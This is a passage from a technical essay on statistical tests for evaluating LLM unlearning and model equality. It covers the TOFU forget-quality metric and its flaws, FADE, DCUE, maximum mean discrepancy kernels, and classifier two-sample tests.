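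On the larger forget sets, some models reached high p-values, but their scores on other questions fell sharply, and some wrote gibberish after two passes. A broken model can pass the test because it may assign similarly low probabilities to right and wrong answers, which gives it ratios like those of a model never trained on the forget set. Maini and colleagues therefore plot forget quality against model utility, a combined score on retained authors, real authors and world facts. The plot shows which models have collapsed, but they can still pass the test itself.

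### Why a p-value makes a poor grade

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data. The second column of the table below applies the formula to a fixed gap of 0.2. The other two columns give p-values that Maini and colleagues published for Llama models, with the gap each one implies in brackets. One column compares the never-trained model for each forget set with the original model, which learned all the authors, and the other compares it with the base model before any TOFU training.

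| Questions | Gap of 0.2 | Original model | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.40 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ (0.45) | 0.165 (0.25) |
| 200 | 0.0007 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ (0.41) | 0.030 (0.15) |
| 400 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ (0.33) | 0.003 (0.13) |

A gap of 0.2 passes the test easily with 40 questions but fails badly with 400. In the published results, the original model's gap to its never-trained counterpart shrinks by about a quarter from the smallest forget set to the largest, yet its forget quality gets worse by a factor of more than 10¹⁵. Forget quality therefore cannot be compared across TOFU splits.

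The last column shows a second problem. Neither the base model nor the never-trained model saw the forget set, so there is nothing to forget. Maini and colleagues say the test cannot tell these pairs apart, but 0.030 and 0.003 are both rejections at level 0.05. This is probably because the never-trained model was still trained on the other fictitious authors, which changed how it answers this kind of question. A low forget quality can therefore come from differences unrelated to the forgotten authors.

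High values are hard to rank for a different reason. When the null hypothesis is true and the test is exact, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A perfectly unlearned model is as likely to score near 0.3 as near 0.9, so ranking such models by score would be ranking noise. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem. The researchers took a never-trained model, which scores 1 when compared with itself, and made it unlearn other data. Its forget quality fell to 0.37 for Phi and 0.46 for Llama. They treat this as a lack of robustness in the metric, but neither score is close to rejecting the null hypothesis, so the test's conclusion is unchanged.

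Reporting the gap *D* itself, along with the number of questions, would avoid the dependence on sample size. *D* would still need a baseline, such as the gap between two never-trained models with different seeds.

### Both models answer the same questions

The KS formula assumes two independent samples. In TOFU, both models answer the same questions, so the samples are paired. A question whose false answers are implausible will have a low truth ratio under either model. The two curves therefore move together, and chance gaps between them are smaller than they would be for independent samples.

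Suppose half of each model's scores fall below a certain cut-off, and whether a question scores below it for one model has a correlation of 0.8 with whether it does for the other. If each model were tested on a separate set of 400 questions, the gap between the models' proportions below the cut-off would have a standard deviation of 0.035. With the same 400 questions for both, the standard deviation is only 0.016, but the test still requires a gap of 0.096. A real gap of 0.07 would therefore usually go undetected, even though it is more than four standard deviations from zero.

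The published checks fit this pattern. Maini and colleagues report nine comparisons between Llama models that should match, and all nine p-values are above 0.76. With independent, well-calibrated tests, that would happen about twice in a million tries. These nine comparisons share models and questions, so the true probability is higher, but the test still appears to be conservative, meaning that it raises fewer false alarms than its significance level allows and misses more real differences, which favors the developer.

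The remedy is to swap the two models' scores at random within each question and recompute *D* after each round of swaps, as in the paired permutation tests described earlier. This keeps the statistic sensitive to the whole distribution, which was the reason for avoiding the paired t-test, and gives it a threshold that suits paired data.

Even with the right threshold, *D* does not depend on which score belongs to which question. If one model scores 0.2 on the first question and 0.9 on the second, and the other does the reverse, their curves are identical. The statistic is also poor at detecting knowledge that survives in only a few places. Suppose an unlearned model retains everything about one of the 20 authors it was meant to forget and matches the never-trained model exactly on the other 19. At most 20 of its 400 scores differ from that model's, so *D* is at most 0.05 and forget quality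 is at least 0.70.

### A better score for a model that forgot nothing

Forget quality also depends on which wording of the correct answer goes into the truth ratio. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to make a Llama 3.1 model forget two TOFU authors. They report the logarithm of forget quality, where values closer to zero are better, and it improved from −20.73 before unlearning to −5.03 afterwards. Yet when they asked about the parents of one forgotten author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the model repeated word for word the training answer that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

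When the researchers replaced the paraphrases with the original answers, the score dropped to −31.05 because the unlearned model still gave the original sentences a high probability. The paraphrases were meant to catch models that suppress a fact in one wording and keep it in others, but they did not reveal that this model had kept the original wording.

These numbers are hard to convert into p-values. Cho and colleagues describe them as base-10 logarithms, but with 40 questions per model, even two completely separate sets of scores cannot give a KS p-value below about 2 × 10⁻²³, so −31.05 is impossible. The values would be possible as natural logarithms. On either scale, −5.03 corresponds to a p-value below 0.01, so the KS test correctly rejected equality even with the paraphrases. The improvement from −20.73 is misleading because it looks like progress only if the p-value is treated as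 a score for how well the model forgot.

### Replacing the p-value with a distance

*CLEAR* (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024) extends TOFU with generated portraits of its fictional authors. The researchers tested forget quality before deciding whether to use it. They split their data into ten equal parts and trained ten models, the first on one part, the second on two, and so on up to all ten. They then compared each model's truth ratios with those of the last model. A good measure should show the models getting steadily closer to the last one as their training data grows. The KS p-value was the same for the models trained on 10% and 20% of the data, and it moved in the wrong direction between some of the later models. The Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein distances did better, and the researchers switched to one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance.

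This is weaker evidence against p-values than it may seem. If every comparison uses the same number of questions, the p-value falls whenever *D* rises, so it ranks the models exactly as *D* does. The irregular order must then have come from the KS gap or from chance differences between ten single training runs.

The replacement uses a Jensen–Shannon distance, which does not shrink toward zero merely because the tester adds questions, but the score hardly changes when a model forgets. On the main CLEAR task, the never-trained model scores 1.00 and the original model scores 0.85 before any unlearning. One method, DPO, lowered a combined measure of knowledge of the forget set from 0.35 to 0.22, close to the never-trained model's 0.19, yet its new forget quality was 0.84. The methods that scored much lower had mostly wrecked the model.

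Cho and colleagues went further and dropped the reference answers. Their measure, FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence), has each model generate answers and checks how probable the other model finds them. If *P*(*y*) is the unlearned model's probability of answer *y* to a given question and *Q*(*y*) is the never-trained model's,

FADE = average of log[*Q*(*y*)/*P*(*y*)] over answers from *Q* + average of log[*P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*)] over answers from *P*.

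If the never-trained model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, while the unlearned model gives each half the time, the two terms are 0.19 and 0.22, and FADE is about 0.42. FADE is zero only when the distributions are the same. Each term detects a failure that the other can miss. The first is large if the unlearned model has stopped giving answers that the never-trained model would give, and the second is large if it gives answers that the never-trained model would not.

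Cho and colleagues drew 100 answers per question, without truncation, and compared five unlearning methods. No method achieved a FADE close to that between never-trained models with different seeds, and the FADE for gradient ascent moved further from that baseline as unlearning continued. For example, when asked about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, three never-trained models gave the guess "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" probabilities of about 15%, 41% and 18%. After unlearning with DPO, the probability was around one in a billion, and one of the model's most likely answers was that its understanding did not cover the subject. After gradient ascent, the model repeated the word "narratives".

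FADE is a distance and comes with no null distribution, threshold or p-value. Adding a test of exact equality would achieve little, because a single nonzero log ratio already shows that the two models differ. It is more useful to compare FADE with the variation between training runs, though three seeds give only a rough idea of that variation. FADE also has no upper limit, so a few answers with almost zero probability under one model can dominate it. It penalizes refusals as heavily as gibberish, which suits a developer who wants the two models to be indistinguishable, but not one who only wants the secret kept.

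### DCUE and the missing reference model

Forget quality and FADE both need a model that was never trained on the data to be forgotten, and a developer who has one hardly needs unlearning. Miao and colleagues propose DCUE (Distribution Correction-based Unlearning Evaluation) for cases where the developer fine-tuned a public base model on private data. DCUE uses that base model instead.

1. A language model picks out the core tokens of each correct answer, the few words that carry the fact. Miao and colleagues checked 200 of these extractions by hand and found 97% correct.
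2. For both the unlearned model and the base model, the tester records the probability of each core token in the forget set.
3. The tester computes the KS gap between the two models on these probabilities.
4. The tester computes the same gap on validation questions that neither model trained on. This estimates how much the rest of the fine-tuning has shifted the unlearned model.
5. The tester subtracts the second gap from the first, with a minimum of zero, and looks up the KS p-value for the result.

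Scoring only the core tokens addresses a weakness of measures that credit a model for repeating the question's phrasing. The correction in step 4 also addresses the problem with the base model in the table above, where two models that had never seen the forget set failed the test.

DCUE's final p-value is best understood as a corrected distance on a p-value scale, not as a valid p-value. The KS formula applies to a gap between two samples, not to the difference between two such gaps. In the six published comparisons, never-trained models all score between 0.90 and 1.00, whereas real p-values would be spread between 0 and 1. Subtracting the largest gaps is also unreliable because they can occur at different cut-offs. An unlearned model might differ from the never-trained one at high probabilities while its largest gap from the base model is at low ones, and that difference would not show up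 in the subtraction.

That scale exaggerates small changes. On the largest forget set, the original Llama model has a DCUE score of 4 × 10⁻⁵¹, and the best unlearning method, SimNPO, raises it to 3 × 10⁻⁴². Miao and colleagues list this as a nearly 700-million-fold improvement, but inverting the KS formula shows that the corrected gap shrank by about 9%. They do conclude that none of the methods truly unlearns, which would have been clear from the gap alone.

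### Forget quality in 2026

Dorna and colleagues tested 12 unlearning metrics. They trained 30 models with the TOFU forget set in various forms and 30 without it, and measured how often each metric scored a randomly chosen model from the first group above one from the second. The truth ratio did best, at 95%. It did worse when they retrained unlearned models on the forget set, because many models whose truth ratio had suggested successful unlearning recovered the knowledge faster than a model never trained on that set learned it. Extraction strength, which measures how much of an answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest, had the best overall result.

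The 95% supports the truth ratio as a measure of knowledge but is weak evidence about forget quality, because Dorna and colleagues used an unfolded version of the ratio and did not include the KS p-value among their 12 metrics, though their software computes it. *Open-MMUnlearning* does not resolve whether forget quality is a valid measure either.

 That 2026 framework examines metrics for models that handle images as well as text, and asks whether they can tell real removal from suppression.

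Forget quality is still used as a headline score. By 2025, the maintainers of TOFU were directing users to Dorna and colleagues' software, which includes it. In *Temper-Then-Tilt*, Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026) chose each method's settings mainly by forget quality, then ranked the methods by their average forget quality over five runs. Their own method averaged 0.91 when forgetting 5% of the authors. With an exact test, perfect unlearning would average about 0.5, so the score is probably this high because the test is conservative on paired data and the settings were selected for high p-values.

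The other results show the same weaknesses as in 2024. RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal activations on the forget set, averaged 0.53 on the 5% split, although the model could no longer give useful answers about anything. NPO fell from 0.79 on the 5% split to 0.19 on the 10% split. Part of that drop can be explained by the larger number of questions, because a gap that gives a p-value of 0.79 with 200 questions gives 0.37 with 400.

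## Maximum mean discrepancy: comparing whole outputs by similarity

Forget quality reduces each question to one number, the truth ratio, so its test cannot detect differences that the truth ratio leaves out. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the answers themselves. The tester supplies a kernel, a function that scores how similar two answers are, and MMD measures how much more similar answers from the same model are than answers from different models. It requires only sampled answers, not token probabilities or a list of right and wrong replies. The kernel determines which differences the test can find, and one that works well for most purposes may be poor at finding a rare leak.

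### From similarities to a formula

Let *k*(*x*, *y*) be the similarity of two answers. Let *x* and *x*′ be independent answers from the edited model, with distribution *P*, and let *y* and *y*′ be independent answers from the reference model, with distribution *Q*. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give the squared MMD as

MMD²(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

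where E stands for the average over all possible draws. The first two terms measure how alike each model's answers are, and the third how alike the two models' answers are to each other. If *P* = *Q*, all three averages are equal and the total is zero. Similarity between the models means little by itself, because a model that gives varied answers will have low similarity even to a second sample of its own.

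With *m* answers from one model and *n* from the other, the usual estimate replaces each E with an average over pairs:

average of *k*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) over *i* ≠ *j* + average of *k*(*yᵢ*, *yⱼ*) over *i* ≠ *j* − 2 × average of *k*(*xᵢ*, *yⱼ*) over all *mn* pairs.

The condition *i* ≠ *j* excludes comparisons of an answer with itself. These pairs are always perfectly similar, so including them would make each model look more consistent than it is. Excluding them makes the estimate unbiased, meaning its average over repeated samples equals the true value. The estimate can be negative, even though the true squared distance is never negative, if answers happen to be more similar between the two samples than within them.

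The name comes from a second, equivalent definition. Each function in a set of smooth functions assigns a number to every answer, and MMD is the largest difference between the two models' averages that any of these functions gives. Gretton and colleagues show that the KS gap fits the same definition with a different set of functions. They call the function that gives the largest difference the witness. Up to scaling, its value for an answer *t* is the average similarity of *t* to the edited model's answers minus its average similarity to the reference model's. The witness is useful after a rejection because the p-value doesn't show what differs. The tester can sort the answers by their witness values and read the ones at the top, which are the most typical of the edited model.

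### An example with exact matches

The simplest kernel for text scores a pair of answers 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. With this kernel, the squared MMD is the sum, over all possible answers, of the squared difference between each answer's probabilities under the two models.

Suppose the edited model answers A, A, A, B and the reference model answers B, B, B, A. Each model's four answers form six pairs, three of which match, so both within-model averages are 0.5. Six of the 16 pairs between the models match, an average of 0.375. The estimate is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

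A permutation test shows whether 0.25 is large. The pool holds four A's and four B's, and there are 70 ways to assign four of the eight answers to the edited model.

| A's assigned to the edited model | Number of relabellings | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | −0.33 |
| 1 or 3 | 32 | 0.25 |
| 0 or 4 | 2 | 2.00 |

In 34 of the 70 splits, the estimate is at least 0.25, so the exact p-value is 34/70, or about 0.49. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time, even though the samples look like opposites. The 70 estimates average zero, as they should for an unbiased estimate when the labels carry no information.

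With 20 answers from each model in the same proportions (15 A's and 5 B's from one, 5 A's and 15 B's from the other), the estimate rises to 0.46 and the p-value falls to about 0.004. If those proportions were the true probabilities, the squared MMD would be 0.5 at both sample sizes.

### Bandwidth and universal kernels

Exact matching treats "born in Tel Aviv" and "he was born in Tel Aviv" as no more alike than two unrelated sentences. Most kernels give partial credit. For answers in the form of embeddings, the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

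*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖*x* − *y*‖ is the distance between the two embeddings. The bandwidth σ sets how far apart two answers can be and still count as similar. Two answers at distance 1 have a similarity of 0.61 when σ is 1, practically zero when σ is 0.1, and 0.995 when σ is 10. With a tiny bandwidth every answer is similar only to itself, and with a huge one all answers are equally similar. The estimate goes to zero at both extremes, however much the models differ.

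Gretton and colleagues set σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample, which they describe as a heuristic compromise. Shuffling the model labels does not change this median, so the permutation test keeps its false-positive rate.

The Gaussian kernel is universal, so for data within a bounded range, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Some kernels lack this property, such as a polynomial kernel of degree two, which cannot separate distributions that have the same mean and variance but different tails. With a universal kernel, the test's power against any fixed difference approaches 100% as the sample grows. When the data are embeddings, though, the guarantee covers only differences that the embedding preserves. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that two sentences can have highly similar embeddings even when they differ in the one name that matters.

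The guarantee also doesn't apply to any particular sample size, and no test can offer one that does. Gretton and colleagues prove this with a construction that can be adapted to language models. Model *Q* answers by picking at random from 10,000 stored answers drawn from model *P*. The two distributions are very different, since *Q* can only repeat stored answers. Yet 100 answers from *Q* will contain no repeated pick about 61% of the time, and they are then an ordinary sample from *P*. (Gretton and colleagues give a bound of 63%, which is slightly too high for samples of this size.) Storing more answers can make detection arbitrarily unlikely.

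Exact matching has a more ordinary form of the same problem. It is a universal kernel for answers of limited length, but long answers are rarely identical. If no two answers match, within or across the samples, every similarity is zero, every relabelling gives the same estimate, and the p-value is 1.

### Kernels for text

Gao and colleagues compared several kernels that work directly on text. Besides exact matching, they tried an all-substrings kernel, which multiplies each shared string's counts in the two answers and adds up the products. This kernel is universal and counts shared phrases wherever they appear, but it was so slow that they cut the number of simulations from 100 to 20.

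Their preferred kernel is based on the Hamming distance and counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If each word is a token, "She was born in Rome" and "She was born in Oslo" match at four of five positions. The kernel does not account for shifts, so "Yes she was born in Rome" does not match the first sentence at any position.

The Hamming kernel is not universal. Its MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position, not on which tokens appear together. Suppose two models describe the parents of the forgotten author, whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer, as follows, with every job one token long.

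| | Half the answers | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| First model | florist and developer | barber and pilot |
| Second model | florist and pilot | barber and developer |

The first model gives the complete fact half the time and the second never does. But in both models, "florist" and "barber" each appear in the first position half the time, and "developer" and "pilot" each appear in the last position half the time. The Hamming MMD between the models is therefore exactly zero, and the test would have no real power however large the sample. Exact matching would separate the models after a few dozen answers.

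A kernel can also encode the tester's question. If it scores 1 when both answers leak the secret and 0 otherwise, the squared MMD is the squared difference between the two leak rates, and the test becomes the comparison of leak counts described earlier. Gao and colleagues make the same point about a kernel built from an automatic check of correctness, which turns MMD into a test of equal accuracy. Tests with such kernels cannot detect any other differences in the answers.

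### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues developed these tests for people who pay a company for access to an open model such as Llama and want to know whether the company has altered it. They call this problem Model Equality Testing. The company may, for example, quantize the model (store its weights with fewer bits) to save money, or watermark it by nudging its choice of words so that software can later recognize the text.

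Their main simulations use the 25 Wikipedia prompts and 50-token limit mentioned earlier. The kernel assigns zero similarity to any two answers from different prompts, so the test doesn't count differences between prompts as differences between models. With 250 answers from each model, an average of 10 per prompt, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models.

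The choice of kernel greatly affected the test's power. The table gives the power against altered versions of Llama-3 8B at that sample size. The Levenshtein kernel uses the number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one answer into the other.

| Change to the model | Hamming | Levenshtein | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
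| 8-bit weights | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Exact matching failed, as expected if hardly any 50-token continuations coincide. On coding problems, where identical answers are probably more common, its power against 4-bit weights was 77%. The Levenshtein result is more surprising, since this kernel can handle shifted text. The likely reason is its formula, exp(−distance). Two answers that are 20 changes apart have a similarity of about two in a billion, so for long answers the kernel is little better than exact matching. A formula in which similarity falls more slowly with distance might have done much better.

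Even with the Hamming kernel, power varied widely between models. The test always detected 8-bit weights in Llama-3 70B but detected them only 8% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B, barely above the false-positive rate. It was most consistently weak against fp16, a format that stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. Power was low at 10 answers per prompt and rose slowly as Gao and colleagues added more, while other tests eventually reached full power. This suggests that the fp16 and 32-bit versions differ mainly in ways that leave token frequencies at each position almost unchanged. The Hamming kernel is not universal, so more data would help it little with such differences.

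A change that is hard to detect on one set of prompts may still matter on another. On 20 coding problems, Llama-3.1 8B averaged 67% accuracy at full precision and 39% in fp16, although Llama-3 8B scored 17% in both formats. Differences in sampling settings are easy to detect. When one of the two samples came from the same model at temperature 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1, the test rejected equality at least 97% of the time.

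In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. They also used the estimated MMD to measure the size of each difference. One company's version of Llama-3 8B was 0.03 from the original, about as far as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Unlike the p-value behind forget quality, the estimated MMD does not become more extreme just because the tester collects more answers. It does depend on the kernel and the prompts, so two MMD values are comparable only if they were computed with the same kernel and prompts.

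### What this means for narrow edits

In the further-training experiment, the test used a model's continuations of Wikipedia passages to detect that it had been briefly trained on code. The training used only 1,000 examples and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Gao and colleagues also trained the model on more Wikipedia text, which the test detected sooner. They conclude that the effects of full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, are hard to confine to one kind of text, and note that this may matter for unlearning and model editing.

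If so, a developer who removes a few facts by fine-tuning should expect a good test to reject equality with the original model on unrelated prompts. The rejection would be correct, but it would not show that the model had become worse at anything. The estimated MMD is more informative, especially when compared with the MMD for a change that users already accept, such as 8-bit quantization. The experiment is weaker evidence about methods such as ROME, which alters the weights of a single layer, because Gao and colleagues tested none of them.

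The same side effects complicate the comparison with a never-trained model on targeted prompts. An unlearned model's answers may differ because it retains the secret, or because the extra training shortened its sentences. MMD with a general-purpose kernel combines both differences in one number. Reading the answers with the highest witness values is a quick way to tell which is responsible, and a kernel based on leaks removes most of the ambiguity.

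### Choosing a kernel without cheating

*Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) warns that tuning the kernel on the same data used for the test causes far too many false alarms. Repeating the tuning after every shuffle of the labels would in principle fix this, but it is rarely practical if the kernel contains a neural network. The usual solution is to tune the kernel on one part of the data and run the permutation test on the rest.

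Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, do this with a kernel that has a neural network φ inside it:

*k*(*x*, *y*) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(*x*), φ(*y*)) + ε] *q*(*x*, *y*).

The network turns each observation into a list of features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, and *q* is a Gaussian kernel on the raw observations. The small constant ε ensures that the MMD is zero only for equal distributions, even if the network has learned nothing useful.

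The network that defines the kernel is trained to maximize the estimated squared MMD divided by its estimated standard deviation, a ratio that determines the test's power in large samples. Maximizing the MMD alone would not work, because multiplying a kernel by 10 multiplies the squared MMD by 10 without changing the test.

A learned kernel helps most when similarity needs to be measured differently in different regions of the data. In one artificial example, two distributions have nine clusters with the same centers, but the clusters of one are all round, while each cluster of the other has its own shape. A Gaussian kernel measures similarity the same way everywhere and needs many observations to detect the difference, while a deep kernel can adapt to each cluster. Answers to a mixed set of prompts may have a similar structure.

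Liu and colleagues also compared real handwritten digits with artificial ones. With 400 images from each source, the deep kernel had a power of 99.6%, against 36.3% for a Gaussian kernel with an optimized bandwidth. On particle-physics data with only four variables, the gap was far smaller, 40.3% against 37.6% with 3,000 observations. So training a deep kernel is worth the extra work for complex data such as images, and presumably text, if there is enough training data. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* points out that a kernel trained on too few observations overfits them and does badly on the test data.

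Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, trained deep kernels to distinguish human writing from the output of language models. When the machine-written sample mixed text from several models, the variance of the estimated MMD rose sharply and the test's power became unstable. They therefore left the similarity among machine-written texts out of the training objective, but still used the full MMD for the test. An audit of one edited model might have the same problem because it usually mixes prompts on many subjects.

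Two methods from 2023 use a fixed collection of kernels, such as Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths, instead of splitting the data. The first, MMDAgg, runs a test with each kernel and rejects equality if any of them passes a cut-off, as *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) explains. It uses extra shuffles to find the most lenient cut-off that keeps the overall false-positive rate at the chosen level. This is usually better than a Bonferroni correction, because kernels with similar bandwidths give similar results, and ten nearly identical tests need hardly any correction.

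MMD-FUSE combines the estimates into one statistic before testing. For estimates *T*₁ to *Tᵣ* from *r* kernels, the basic version is

(1/κ) log[average of exp(κ*Tᵢ*)],

where κ is now a number close to the sample size. This is a soft version of the maximum. With 100 answers per model and estimates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10, it gives about 0.089. Since the tester recomputes the whole formula after each shuffle, one permutation test covers all the kernels. Both methods remain standard, and *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) uses them as comparison methods for a new test. They can only be as good as the kernels in the collection, so adding bandwidths to an embedding that ignores names will not help to find a leaked name.

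### Small, concentrated differences

MMD works best when two distributions differ slightly over a wide range. But residual behavior is often confined to a narrow range, as when two models answer alike except that one occasionally gives a particular sentence.

Suppose both models give the same refusal half the time, and the edited model gives the forgotten name in 5% of its answers, while the never-trained model never does. All other answers are different from one another. With exact matching, the leak adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the squared MMD. But if each model gives 100 answers, chance differences in the number of refusals make the estimate vary with a standard deviation of about 0.007, nearly three times what the leak adds, so the test would usually miss the leak. Directly comparing five leaks with none gives a one-sided p-value of 0.03.

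MMD gives a gap of five percentage points the same weight whether it occurs in a common answer, where it could easily be chance, or in an answer that the reference model never gives. Gretton and colleagues acknowledged a related concern in 2012, noting that for a finite list of possible answers, the sum of squared differences may be a worse statistic than Pearson's chi-squared, which divides each squared difference by the expected probability.

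*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* builds a permutation test on a statistic that extends this idea to any kernel. DrMMD, short for de-regularized MMD, is

DrMMD(*P*, *Q*) = (1 + τ) ‖(Σ_*Q* + τ*I*)^(−1/2) (μ_*P* − μ_*Q*)‖².

Here μ_*P* and μ_*Q* are the average features of the two models' answers, and the squared length of their difference is the ordinary squared MMD. The operator Σ_*Q* measures how strongly each feature is present in the reference model's answers, *I* is the identity operator, and τ is a positive constant. The formula therefore gives less weight to differences in features that are common in the reference model's answers than to differences in rare features.

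With exact matching it reduces to something much simpler. If *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the probabilities of answer *i* under the two models,

DrMMD = (1 + τ) × sum over *i* of (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)² / (*qᵢ* + τ).

As τ approaches zero, this becomes Pearson's chi-squared, and for very large τ it approaches the squared MMD. In the example above, with τ = 0.01, the leak's 0.0025 is divided by 0.01, while the same gap in refusals would be divided by 0.51, so the leak counts 51 times as much.

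*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* measures the effect on Expo-1D, a benchmark modelled on the search for new particles. The reference data are energies that become exponentially rarer as they increase. The alternative adds a narrow bump at an energy of 4, with a standard deviation of 0.01. At the largest size tested, the bump holds just under 5% of the data. With 1,000 observations from each distribution, about 46 values would then fall within 0.02 of the bump's center in the alternative sample, and probably none or one in the reference sample. Ordinary MMD nevertheless had low power for small bumps, since most bandwidths suited to the whole range blur the narrow peak. DrMMD had higher power at every bump size, reaching 0.96.

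This advantage depends on the shape of the difference. A second set of experiments used 5,000 observations per sample and a stricter significance level of 0.023. It also included KALE, a similar statistic based on another measure of divergence.

| Bump | MMD | DrMMD | KALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, 0.35% of the data | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Wide, 4.3% of the data | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.32 |

Each figure comes from 100 trials and could be off by up to about 10 percentage points, but MMD clearly wins on the wide bump and loses on the narrow one. It also did best on gentle waves added to a uniform distribution, where, according to theory, no test can do substantially better. A tester who cannot predict the form of the difference can combine several statistics, as MMDAgg combines kernels. Such a combined test came second to MMD on the waves.

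These benchmarks have one or two numbers per observation, and text answers are far more complicated. The same study also applies DrMMD to unlearned image classifiers but does not use it to find leaked sentences. For a known secret, counting leaks is simpler and probably more powerful than any of these statistics. DrMMD is more promising when the tester suspects that something specific has survived but cannot list in advance the sentences that would reveal it.

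## Classifier tests: can a trained judge tell the two models apart?

In a classifier two-sample test, the tester trains a classifier to guess which of two models wrote an answer, then checks whether its guesses about new answers beat chance. Unlike MMD, this test doesn't require the tester to choose a kernel. It can find differences that nobody thought to look for. Many unlearned models are easy to recognize this way, often by side effects that have little to do with the removed knowledge.

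### From labelled answers to a p-value

Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe the test for any two sets of observations. The steps below apply it to an edited model and a never-trained model that each answer the same 40 prompts 10 times.

1. Label each of the 800 answers with the model that gave it.
2. Pick 20 of the prompts at random for training, with all their answers, and hold out the other 20.
3. Train a classifier on the 400 training answers. For any answer, it should estimate the probability that the edited model wrote it.
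4. Run the classifier on the 400 held-out answers. Attribute an answer to the edited model if the estimate is above 1/2, and count the correct attributions.
5. Compare the count with chance.

If both models have the same output distribution, no classifier can do better than guessing. The number of correct attributions then behaves like the number of heads in 400 fair coin tosses, with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 10. If the classifier gets 220 right (55%), the p-value is the probability of 220 or more heads, which is about 0.025, so the test rejects equality at level 0.05. The p-value is one-sided because a real difference should raise the accuracy above 50%.

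This calculation is still safe when several answers share a prompt, as long as both models answer each held-out prompt equally often. A classifier that attributes every answer about a certain author to the edited model is then right exactly half the time on prompts about that author. If each model has its own prompts, the right and wrong guesses no longer balance, and the classifier may learn only which topics go with which model.

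Lopez-Paz and Oquab split individual observations at random into training and test sets. With language models, answers to the same prompt are often nearly identical, so a classifier that has seen some of them in training can recognize the rest. Splitting by prompt instead shows whether the classifier can tell the two models apart on prompts it has never seen.

This split makes leaked facts harder to detect, which matters a great deal for unlearning. A classifier trained on answers about other authors cannot learn that the name Moshe Ben-David helps identify which model wrote an answer about the author born in Tel Aviv. It can learn only signs that recur across prompts, and most of those are stylistic. A tester looking for leaked facts should either give the classifier the correct answer alongside each output, or divide each prompt's answers between training and testing and limit the conclusion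 to those prompts.

### What the split and the count lose

Half the answers in the example went into training and contributed nothing to the count. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, the test has *n* held-out answers and *z* is the normal cut-off for the chosen level (1.645 for 0.05), Lopez-Paz and Oquab give the approximate power as

Φ[(ε√*n* − *z*/2) / √(¼ − ε²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a true accuracy of 55% and 400 held-out answers, the power is about 64%. Moving 200 of those answers into training cuts it to 41%, unless the extra training raises the accuracy. To break even, the accuracy would have to rise to about 57%. A flexible classifier may need that much training data, while a simple one leaves more answers for the test but can miss complicated differences.

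Comparing the number of correct answers with coin tosses can also lose statistical power. Suppose the edited model leaks in 10 of its 200 held-out answers, the never-trained model leaks in none of its 200, and a classifier attributes only the leaks to the edited model. The classifier is right 210 times out of 400, for a binomial p-value of 0.17. But if the tester shuffles the labels of the held-out answers, all ten leaks are labeled as the edited model's in only about one shuffle in a thousand. The binomial test treats all 400 answers as coin tosses, while the score in each shuffle depends only on how the ten leaks are labeled. Shuffling does not require retraining the classifier, because it never saw the held-out labels.

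Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) proved in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* that the power of a permutation test on held-out accuracy approaches 100% as the data grow, provided the classifier's true accuracy stays above 50% by some fixed margin. The result holds even if the classifier is far from the best possible one.

For two normal distributions that differ slightly in their means, an accuracy test based on a linear classifier needs roughly 1.8 times as much data as the best available test to reach the same power (a relative efficiency of 1/√π, or about 0.56). Based on this result and later experiments, Kim and colleagues offer practical advice that they admit is partly intuition. They recommend a specialized statistic when the tester can say what difference would matter and has a powerful statistic for it. They prefer a classifier when data are plentiful and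 highly structured and the possible differences are hard to specify.

### Scores instead of verdicts

Accuracy counts a correct prediction the same whether the classifier's estimated probability was 0.51 or 0.99. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) instead builds a statistic from the estimated probabilities. The resulting test approximates the likelihood-ratio test, which is the most powerful test when both distributions are known, so in large samples it should avoid the information loss caused by using accuracy.

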